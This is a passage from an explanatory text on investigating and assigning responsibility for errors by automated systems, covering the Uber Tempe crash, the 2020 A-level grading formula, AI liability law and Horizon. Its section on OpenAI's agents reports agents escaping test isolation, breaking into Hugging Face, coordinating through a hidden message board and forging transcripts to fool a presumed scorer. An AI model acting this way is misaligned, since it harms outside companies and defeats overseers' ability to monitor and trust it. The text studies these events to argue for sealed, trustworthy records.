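Investigators also need evidence, and aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the machine's internal state. This record could be more informative than a flight recorder's, which includes the pilots' words and actions but not their thoughts, because it could show how the machine classified an object and which action it selected.

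A recorder is little use unless someone is entitled to read it, so a later project, described by UWE Bristol, set out to develop the technology and the investigation procedures together. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) drafted a framework for investigating accidents involving social robots, which are robots that interact with people. They wanted these investigations to be as rigorous as those for air and rail accidents, and argued that social robotics without them would be as irresponsible as aviation without air accident investigation.

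### What must a record contain?

The best test of a record is whether somebody can use it to replay the decision: run the same system on the same input and get the same output. The investigator can then rerun it with one fact changed, as each side's expert could in court. Suppose the applicant whom the invented lender refused complains six months later. By then the lender has corrected her file, replaced its weighted sum with the small network and raised its threshold. To replay her refusal, it needs all of the following:

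| Item | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Input | The corrected file leads to approval, so only the old file reveals the clerk's false entry. |
| Model version | The weighted sum gave her −0.3, but the network gives −0.7. |
| Settings | Some systems choose partly at random, and a change in how software prepares the data can change the result. |
| Output | If the replay does not give −0.3, something else has changed. |
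| Threshold | Her correct score of +0.6 passes at 0 but fails at 1.4. |
| Human action | The loan officer may have seen the score and ignored it, or never opened the file. |
| Time | The lender must know which version and threshold applied that day. |

If the system looks things up on the internet, the record must also include what it found, because the page may have changed since.

A replay does not show why training produced the system's weights. To explain that, the investigator also needs the training data and some account of the choices people made when they built the system. The drawback of keeping all this is that the lender would be storing old financial records about people it turned away. It would have to limit who can read them and would eventually have to delete them, but only after the people affected have had a fair chance to complain.

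### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed her. Uber employed the person at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary. Two months later, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee could say only that the first fatal collision involving an autonomous car had brought the technology under closer scrutiny. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published the causes in November 2019.

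Uber's system had kept a record of the objects it detected, the label it gave each one and where it predicted they would go. The NTSB used it to reconstruct the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the next lane |
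| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car begins to slow and an alarm sounds |

The sensors therefore detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the system failed to predict where she was going. The NTSB traced this failure to the design. The system used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's label changed, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared, even though she was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a pedestrian crossing, so it never labelled her a pedestrian.

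At 43 miles per hour, or about 19 metres a second, the car would have needed about 26 metres to stop if it braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared. It was about 48 metres from Herzberg when the system predicted that she would continue along the next lane. When the system registered an emergency, the car was about 23 metres away, too close to stop in time at that braking rate.

Even then, the car did not brake at once. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency and relied on the safety driver during that second. They had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's system was driving.

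A camera inside the car showed that Vasquez spent about a third of the journey looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that she had been watching her phone and that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. The other factors the NTSB listed included Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

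The order of these findings is open to question. Uber had given a person the dull job of watching a machine, which people are known to do badly. The system it built depended on her in an emergency but warned her only when it was too late. But the NTSB reported both her failure and the company's, which an inquiry looking for one culprit might not have done.

The recording also made it possible to test revised software on the same events. Uber told the NTSB that it had run a new version on the sensor data from that night, and that this version would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. The result deserves some caution because Uber was testing its own repair.

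The timeline contains each label but does not explain why the classifier switched between "vehicle" and "bicycle". This gap is less of an obstacle to preventing another death than it may seem, because any classifier will sometimes change its label for an object in the dark, and a safe design has to handle such changes. Uber could stop its software from discarding the object's earlier positions without knowing why the labels had changed.

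### The A-level grades of 2020

England's A-level grades in 2020 came from a formula that did not use machine learning, and its designers could explain every step. The case is useful here because it shows that people can fully explain a decision and still be unable to justify it.

The Government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked schools to estimate each pupil's grade in each subject and to rank the pupils. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous. Accepting them would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 per cent to about 38 per cent, and the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep the pattern of grades similar to earlier years. For larger classes, Ofqual therefore used only the teachers' rankings and ignored their estimates.

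For each school and subject, the formula first worked out what share of pupils should get each grade:

*P*ₖ = *C*ₖ + *r*(*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)

Here *C*ₖ is the share of the school's pupils who got grade *k* in that subject over the previous three years. *q*ₖ and *p*ₖ are the shares that national patterns would predict from the earlier exam results of this year's pupils and of the previous years' pupils. Their difference raises or lowers the school's quota if this year's pupils are stronger or weaker than the previous ones. The fraction *r* is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Ofqual then gave out the grades in rank order and made some final adjustments to keep the national totals in line.

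In an invented example, a school has a class of 20. Over the previous three years, nobody there got an A*, 10 per cent got an A, 30 per cent a B, 40 per cent a C and 15 per cent a D, and 5 per cent failed. If this year's pupils resemble their predecessors, *q* and *p* are equal and the quotas match those percentages. The top two pupils get As, and neither can get an A*, however good they are. The next six get Bs, and so on down to the last pupil, who fails even if his teachers were sure he would pass.

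Suppose this year's class is stronger. National patterns predict 10 per cent A*s for it, compared with 5 per cent for earlier classes, and Ofqual has earlier results for 80 per cent of the pupils. The quota for A* becomes 0 + 0.8 × (10 − 5), or 4 per cent. In a class of 20 this is less than one pupil, so the top pupil's grade may depend on rounding. Her earlier results helped raise the class's quota but have no separate effect on her grade.

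Ofqual published the results on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades: 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three. It had left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Pupils saw at once that something was wrong. Huy Duong, a pupil's father, had already worked out from public information that nearly 40 per cent of grades would fall.

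The formula also affected some kinds of school more than others, which could not be seen from any single pupil's grade. Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates for very small classes, because a school's past results are a poor guide to how five pupils will do. Private schools have more small classes, and the share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges.

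On 17 August the Government and Ofqual gave way, and pupils received the teachers' grade or the formula's, whichever was higher. The formula had done what its designers intended, though the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm". In September Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the basic mistake had been to think the public would ever accept the formula. This seems right, and it traces the error back from the formula to the decision to match earlier years' grades when there were no exams to show which pupils had earned them.

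A pupil who asked why Ofqual's formula gave her a B in 2020 could have received a complete and accurate answer: her teachers ranked her third, and in most years only two pupils at her school had done better than a B. That explains her grade but gives no reason to think she deserved it. The formula broke no rule and used no false facts. It predicted her grade, and nobody will know whether the prediction was wrong because she never sat the exam. When Ofqual tested its approach on the 2019 results, it reportedly matched about 60 per cent of the grades exactly. However, it had to rank those pupils by their actual exam marks, an advantage teachers did not have in 2020.

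### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the most recent case, investigators had a written account of the software's reasoning, which Uber's car could not supply. In July 2026, the AI company OpenAI was testing how well two of its language models could attack computer systems. It ran them as agents, which are programs that use tools to carry out long tasks and write out their reasoning as they go. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

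Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI connected the attack to the agents only on 20 July, after an alert about its internal systems the day before. Responders following up the alert found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the attack.

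OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, and an OpenAI team had noticed by the end of the month. On 27 June, responders investigating another alert linked it to agents that were using the store as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity made the store crash. OpenAI then found that agents had taken control of the store. It replaced the store and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. Agents had created a new message board by the following evening. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its staff had the records and had interpreted some of them correctly,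 but their findings did not reach the people who could have acted on them.

### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI invited researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that contained both the agents' actions and their reasoning.

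Each agent's task was to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to do in this way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the published paper about the test and concluded that this scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They hardly needed to steal the flag, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce it for any task. In July, the obvious explanation had been the one Fortune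 (2026) reported, that the agents were searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass the test.

No such scorer existed. OpenAI had never switched on that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. (Here, "concluded" is shorthand for what the agents wrote and then acted on.) The false assumption appears in what they wrote. A log of actions alone would have shown agents downloading private test data, which would probably have supported the simpler story about stolen answers.

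Written reasoning can leave out what changed a model's answer, so the investigators were right to compare it with the agents' messages to one another and with the order of events. For example, one of the main organising agents hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also run the test programs, and it sent other agents to check. They found no connection, and the organiser then appeared to stop pursuing the attack, as we would expect if its stated purpose was the real one. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.

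A better test would be to run the same agents again after telling them truthfully that nobody would read their transcripts. If they did not attack Hugging Face this time, the supposed scorer was probably the reason for the original attack. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. That was a sensible precaution, and the experiment is still possible because OpenAI has kept the model.

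### Can investigators trust the records?

The records were unusually full, but they had gaps. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them. They checked their method against 20 actions whose exact times OpenAI could retrieve. Resets had also wiped parts of many transcripts. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

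Some of the agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts to deceive the scorer, and at least 96 transcripts contain false entries about what the agent did. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they point out that a more skilful forgery would be harder to find. An ethical black box must therefore be out of reach of the system it records, much as a flight recorder is sealed against the crew. The agents did not seem interested in falsifying their written reasoning, and the investigators are not sure why.

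The investigators also had far more material than anyone could read, with many transcripts running to millions of words or fragments of words, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, the other of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and invented differences between two sets of transcripts in another piece of work. One described how an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out deliberate deception by the model, though they noticed none.

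The investigators were also working at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the period they examined, agreed the questions with them, and could remove confidential information from their report. They took no fee and spent six days at the company. They praise its openness and say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. Their remit did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI says it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. That training may have caused the behaviour, but nobody independent has tested whether it did. The NTSB, by contrast, did not need Uber's invitation, and it could criticise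 the company's safety culture and the state that had let it test its cars.

### Comparing the three investigations

| | Uber | A-levels | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The car predicted a pedestrian's path wrongly and braked too late | Schools' past results limited pupils' grades | Agents under test broke into another company |
| Who noticed | Everyone, at once | Pupils, on results day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later |
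| Records | Sensor data, labels, video of the driver | Formula, past results, teachers' rankings | Messages, actions, written reasoning |
| Cause established | An inattentive driver, poor design and weak supervision | A decision to match earlier years' grades | Impossible tasks, weak isolation and, probably, a false assumption about scoring |
| Still unknown | Why the labels kept changing | What each pupil would have achieved | How training produced the behaviour |

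The investigators of the two learned systems made substantial progress without explaining any network's internal calculations. They found choices that people had made outside the model and could make differently next time, such as discarding an object's earlier positions or giving agents tasks that nobody could complete. This is encouraging for accident prevention, but it helps less when the learned rule itself causes the wrong decision, as it would if a lender's network had learned from false records about other borrowers. Even a perfect recording of one refusal would not be enough then, and the investigator would have to examine the training data and many other decisions.

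These cases were also notorious. A woman had died, hundreds of thousands of grades had changed, and one well-known company had broken into another. The lender's refusal of our applicant would not make the news, so whether anyone could trace it depends largely on what records the law requires the lender to keep.

### Who must keep records and report incidents?

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems are working. Providers and users must normally keep these logs for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote identification systems whose matches two people must normally confirm. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked it.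 The list omits the model version and the match threshold, so a company could comply and still be unable to reproduce a decision.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The provider must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a loan refused because of a clerk's mistake would probably not count.

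Neither the Article 12 duty nor the reporting duty applies yet, because both cover high-risk systems, for which the rules were delayed. Since August 2025, separate rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It is less clear how far these rules cover an unreleased model under test, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California's own reporting law, in force since January 2026, mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury or that show an increased risk of catastrophe.

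The UK has no general duty to log automated decisions or report serious mistakes by AI systems, but some narrower duties are in force. Makers of medical devices, including diagnostic software, must report serious incidents to the medicines regulator. Police forces must log who consults or alters the personal data in their automated systems. Such a log would show which Durham officer had opened a suspect's record, but not which version of HART had rated the suspect or which data it had used.

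The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to what Winfield asked for. It allows the Transport Secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. The inspectors will have legal powers to obtain evidence, and their job is to reduce the risk of harm, not to establish blame or liability. But most of the Act takes effect only when ministers make further regulations, and the Government's target for the full scheme has been the second half of 2027. The Act is also written mainly for vehicles that the Government has authorised to drive themselves, so a prototype with a safety driver, like the one that killed Elaine Herzberg, might not qualify.

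## Who is answerable when nobody can explain the error?

Accident investigators leave blame and compensation to others. People who have lost money, health or liberty through a machine's mistake still want somebody to answer for it, and no court can order a model to pay them. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that perhaps nobody is answerable.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

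Matthias starts from the condition, which most people accept, that it is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. Having control means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives based on them.

With ordinary machines, whoever controls the machine is responsible for what it does. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and hands control to the operator through the operating manual, which lets her predict what will happen when she uses it. She is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as specified. Otherwise, the manufacturer is. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

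Learning machines disrupt this arrangement because neither party can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The system has changed its own settings since the manufacturer delivered it, and the building's owner never chose the new ones. The mistake is also not a flaw in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

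Matthias adds two premises that rule out the obvious solutions. The first is that people cannot supervise these machines closely enough to regain control, because the machines are too fast, have information that people lack, or work where no expert is available. For example, a remote clinic that had a pathologist to check its cancer-detection program would not need the program. The second is that society will not give the machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the work. He concludes that there is a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

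Matthias requires more control than we usually do before holding people responsible. He thinks they must have been able to predict or prevent the particular error, and in a footnote he dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that an error won't happen. But we often hold people responsible when they had only statistical knowledge of a risk. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with worn brakes cannot predict which one will crash, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. People who deploy a learned system likewise control whether to use it, what to use it for, how to test it, who watches it and when to withdraw it, so they can answer for those choices.

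Matthias partly concedes this. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling self-adjusting lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate issue. He also writes that society as a whole has decided to accept the risk of using a cancer program whose limits are known in advance. But a minister or a hospital manager approves the purchase, and a patient can reasonably ask that person to defend the decision.

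This reply does not close the gap completely. Suppose a hospital tests its program properly, monitors it and warns its doctors about its limits, and the program still misses a tumour, as any program sometimes will. Nobody has done anything wrong, so nobody deserves blame, just as when a careful operation fails. The patient may still need money. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but the law can make an organisation pay compensation without finding it at fault.

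### Blame for the nearest human

When nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, people may blame somebody anyway. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the person they blame a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system, despite having had little control over what happened, may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

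The prosecutors' decisions after Elaine Herzberg's death fit this description fairly well. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors did charge Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, but Uber had delayed the car's braking, turned off Volvo's emergency brakes and reduced the number of operators in the car.

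Elish's point also tells against closing Matthias's gap by declaring a human reviewer responsible when she lacks the time or information to catch errors.

### What witnesses told Parliament

Dave Coplin of Microsoft told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016 that the people who make an algorithm must be accountable for its outcome, and that the Government should provide a "safety net" to ensure that they are. However, makers do not control everything their customers do. A hospital might use a program on children even though its maker had tested it only on adults.

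Alan Winfield gave a wider answer, naming designers, manufacturers, owners and operators. His list includes nearly everyone with influence over the system and rightly leaves out the machine. But it doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the four groups, and each can blame the others.

In the committee's later inquiry, witnesses discussed strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. Pavel Klimov worried about imposing it on a system's users, because they may be innocent and have no idea why the machine went wrong. Adrian Weller thought the law already had ways of assigning accountability. He suggested that strict liability might suit some settings if lawmakers took care over the incentives it created.

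Klimov's objection is good when the user is a clerk or a family doctor. It is weaker when the user is a bank or a hospital trust, which chose the system, benefits from it, can insure against its errors and can demand an indemnity from the supplier. The injured patient is innocent too, so sparing every innocent user would leave the patient to bear the loss.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the committee that leaving such questions to the courts can be expensive and stressful for everyone affected, because judges develop the common law only after something has gone wrong.

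### A missed tumour and the law of negligence

A man with a persistent cough has a chest x-ray at an NHS hospital. Software from a private company rates the image as normal, and a radiologist glances at it and agrees. Ten months later, another hospital finds a lung tumour that was visible on the first x-ray. To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused him harm. He must show that each of these is more likely than not.

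The duty of care is easy to prove against the hospital, which owes one to all its patients. A wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove breach. Under a rule from the 1957 *Bolam* case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did, although a court may reject an opinion that does not withstand logical analysis.

Negligence law makes it easiest to sue over the conduct of the nearest human, here the radiologist, as Elish would expect. Another radiologist can look at the x-ray and say whether any competent doctor would have seen the tumour, and neither of them needs to know how the software works. If the first radiologist was careless, her employer pays. But the claim fails if most doctors would also have missed the tumour, and faint tumours are presumably the reason the hospital bought the software.

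The patient could argue instead that the hospital was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the software. The software's opacity is only a minor obstacle to this argument, because the evidence is in purchasing records, trial results and earlier complaints, which a court can order the hospital to disclose. If the company had warned that the program did badly on images from older x-ray machines, and the hospital used it with one anyway, the patient could show carelessness without explaining how the network works.

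A claim against the company is harder. The patient must identify something careless in how it built the program, and cannot tell from one wrong output which choice produced it. Courts sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as one did in 1865 after sacks of sugar fell on a man outside a London warehouse. They are unlikely to do that here, because even careful developers produce software that misses some tumours.

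Opacity causes most trouble over causation. Suppose the company's documents show that it carelessly left images from older machines out of the training data. The patient must still prove that better training would have led the program to find *his* tumour. Say the program misses 10 tumours in every 100 on such images, and a properly trained version misses six. If the new version also finds every tumour that the old one found, better training would have saved four of the ten patients whose tumours the program missed:

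(10 − 6) / 10 = 40 per cent

Our patient therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being one of the four, which is less than the law requires. If the other nine bring the same claim on the same evidence, all ten lose, although the company's carelessness harmed four of them. If the new version missed only three tumours, his chance would be 70 per cent and he might win, though English judges are wary of deciding cases on statistics alone.

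The patient would do better to have an expert run the properly trained version of the system on his x-ray. If it found the tumour, that would be good evidence, but the company could reply that the new version differs in other ways. A third version, just as accurate overall, might also have missed the tumour.

Finally, he must prove that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a patient's cancer treatment and reduced his chance of a cure from 42 per cent to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected the claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay. Claimants face this difficulty even when no software is involved, and software adds others.

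### The same tumour and product liability

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product must compensate people injured by the defect, however careful the producer was. The patient therefore does not have to prove carelessness, but he does have to prove that the software was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused his injury.

The Act defines a product as goods or electricity. A program built into an x-ray machine is probably covered as part of the machine. If the hospital downloads the program or uses it over the internet, a court might decide that it is not goods, and the patient's claim could fail before the court considered his tumour.

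A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The claimant does not have to explain the fault in detail. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), the Court of Appeal upheld a judgment for a cyclist whose handlebar had broken, without requiring him to prove exactly how the defect had arisen. This helps people harmed by opaque software, since they need not identify which weights caused the error.

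The patient still needs to show that there was a defect, and a missed tumour is weaker evidence of one than a broken handlebar. If the program misses five tumours in 100 and radiologists miss ten, one miss proves very little. The patient needs figures for many other people, which the company probably holds, and even those may not prove a defect. In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a man with a metal hip joint relied on statistics that seemed to show a high failure rate. Closer analysis undermined them, and the Supreme Court held that he had not proved a defect.

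Our patient's best argument would be that the program is worse at reading a particular kind of image. If it misses 20 tumours in 100 on x-rays from older machines, and the company sold it for use with those machines without a warning, he has a strong case that it was less safe than people could expect. He must then link that weakness to his own x-ray, which again requires some of the arithmetic above.

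The company also has defences. It is not liable if the defect did not exist when it supplied the program, which could matter if the program has changed since. It is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The company might argue that nobody could have found such a weakness inside a large network, but this defence should fail here because a test on images from older machines would have revealed the weakness without anyone looking inside.

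### What the EU's new directive changes

The European Union has rewritten its rules with cases like this in mind. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that makers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, on which the British Act is based.

If our patient had fallen ill in Munich and the software were new enough, he would not have to argue that it was a product, because the directive expressly includes software, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Once he had enough evidence to make his claim plausible, he could ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets.

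He would still have the burden of proof, but the directive lightens it with presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose what it was ordered to, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a defect is established and typically causes this kind of harm, the court must presume that it did so in this case.

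Another presumption, which deals most directly with opacity, applies when the claimant has had disclosure but still faces excessive difficulty in proving his case, particularly because of technical complexity. If he shows that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused his injury, the court must presume whichever of the two he cannot otherwise prove. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

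It isn't obvious how much the presumption helps. In England, where the ordinary standard of proof is "more likely than not", a claimant who can show that something is likely is already close to proving it. The presumption may help more in countries whose courts demand greater certainty. Our patient with a 40 per cent chance might still lose. Disclosure seems the more valuable reform, because it could give him the error rates on older machines.

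The directive also makes companies answerable for what happens after sale. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. A manufacturer cannot rely on the defence that a defect appeared later if the cause was a software update, or the lack of one needed for safety, within its control. This resolves much of the problem in Matthias's lift example, at least when somebody is injured. The stranded executive would get no compensation under the directive, because it does not cover a missed business deal.

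The directive is not part of English law. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, took on a review of the 1987 Act in 2025, partly because of doubts about software and AI. It planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026.

The Commission had also warned, in its July 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*, that autonomous and adaptive systems may cause harm for which no person is liable, partly because they are opaque. The paper made no recommendations, but raised the radical possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, as companies have, so that claimants could sue them. Unlike a company, an AI system would have no assets except those somebody gave it. Unless the law required owners to fund or insure it, legal personality could protect the people who profit from the system and leave the injured patient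 with a worthless judgment.

### Who answers for a self-driving car?

Parliament has gone further in assigning liability for self-driving cars than for any other machine-learning system. In 2016 the Government proposed to extend compulsory motor insurance to accidents in which the car was in control. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 adopted a simpler version. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

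The victim has to prove that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the software had a defect. Any argument about the neural network comes later, between an insurer and a manufacturer, who can both afford experts. The error is still just as hard to explain, but the victim no longer bears the consequences of that difficulty, which seems to me the fairest part of the scheme.

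The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to accept the role of "authorised self-driving entity" before a car may legally drive itself. The company then answers to the regulator for how the car drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company or require it to put things right. The company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

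The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is on. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car. If the system signals her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving once the time allowed has run out. That time must be long enough for her to prepare, and the car must be able to handle the situation safely if she does not respond. Uber's system sounded its alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The Act would not allow a company to treat so short a warning as a proper handover and hold the driver responsible.

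The 2024 Act, which is not yet fully in force, depends on a regulator that authorises each type of vehicle. The 2018 Act relies on compulsory insurance, which motorists already had. Hospitals and lenders have no equivalent scheme for their software.

### What must a public body know about bought-in software?

A public body can break the law by failing to find out enough about software it buys, even if nobody proves the software made a mistake. The Court of Appeal decided this in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* in August 2020.

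South Wales Police used live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use in court after the force deployed it near him in Cardiff, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The court found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found the force's data protection assessment inadequate.

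The most important finding for opaque software concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give proper thought to eliminating discrimination. The force had never tried to establish, directly or through independent checks, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not reveal details of the training data, which were commercially confidential. The court thought the manufacturer's refusal was understandable, but held that it did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty.

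The force pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The court did not accept that this check could replace the force's duty to look into the risk beforehand, since people also make mistakes. The force had examined the people the software flagged, but it had automatically deleted everyone else's data. It therefore did not know who had walked past the cameras and could not tell whether the software flagged some groups too often.

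The court in *Bridges* required the police to ask whether their face-matching software was biased, though it made no finding that it was. Testing can answer that question, and nobody had to explain why the network matched one face with another. The National Physical Laboratory tested the system in 2023. At lower thresholds, the system wrongly flagged black people more often than others, but at higher thresholds the difference was not statistically significant. The police could therefore reduce the bias by choosing a higher threshold, whether or not anyone could explain its cause.

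The judgment has limits. The equality duty binds only public bodies and private bodies that carry out public functions, so it would not apply to our lender. The duty concerns discrimination, not accuracy in general. A body that makes proper inquiries may still decide to use an imperfect system.

### Horizon and the computer that was presumed to work

The Post Office's Horizon system shows what can happen when the law presumes that a machine is working correctly. Horizon was conventional accounting software from Fujitsu, whose engineers could in principle trace its faults. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), English courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds of these convictions through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

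Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office objected to this rule, telling the Law Commission that it might need computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters and that such cases might fail over "technical requirements". In 1997 the Commission recommended repealing section 69, and Parliament did so.

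The legal commentator Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that an older common-law rule then returned, under which the court presumes that the computer was working unless the defendant shows otherwise. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), if the defendant can show that the software *may* have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it was working.

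Raising a doubt about the software was harder than it sounds. Suppose Horizon showed that £20,000 was missing from a branch, and the subpostmistress knew that she had not taken it. She needed evidence of a fault, such as error logs or reports of similar faults elsewhere. Fujitsu and the Post Office had that evidence and did not properly disclose it. She had only her own word and an unexplained shortfall, so to a court she looked very much like a thief.

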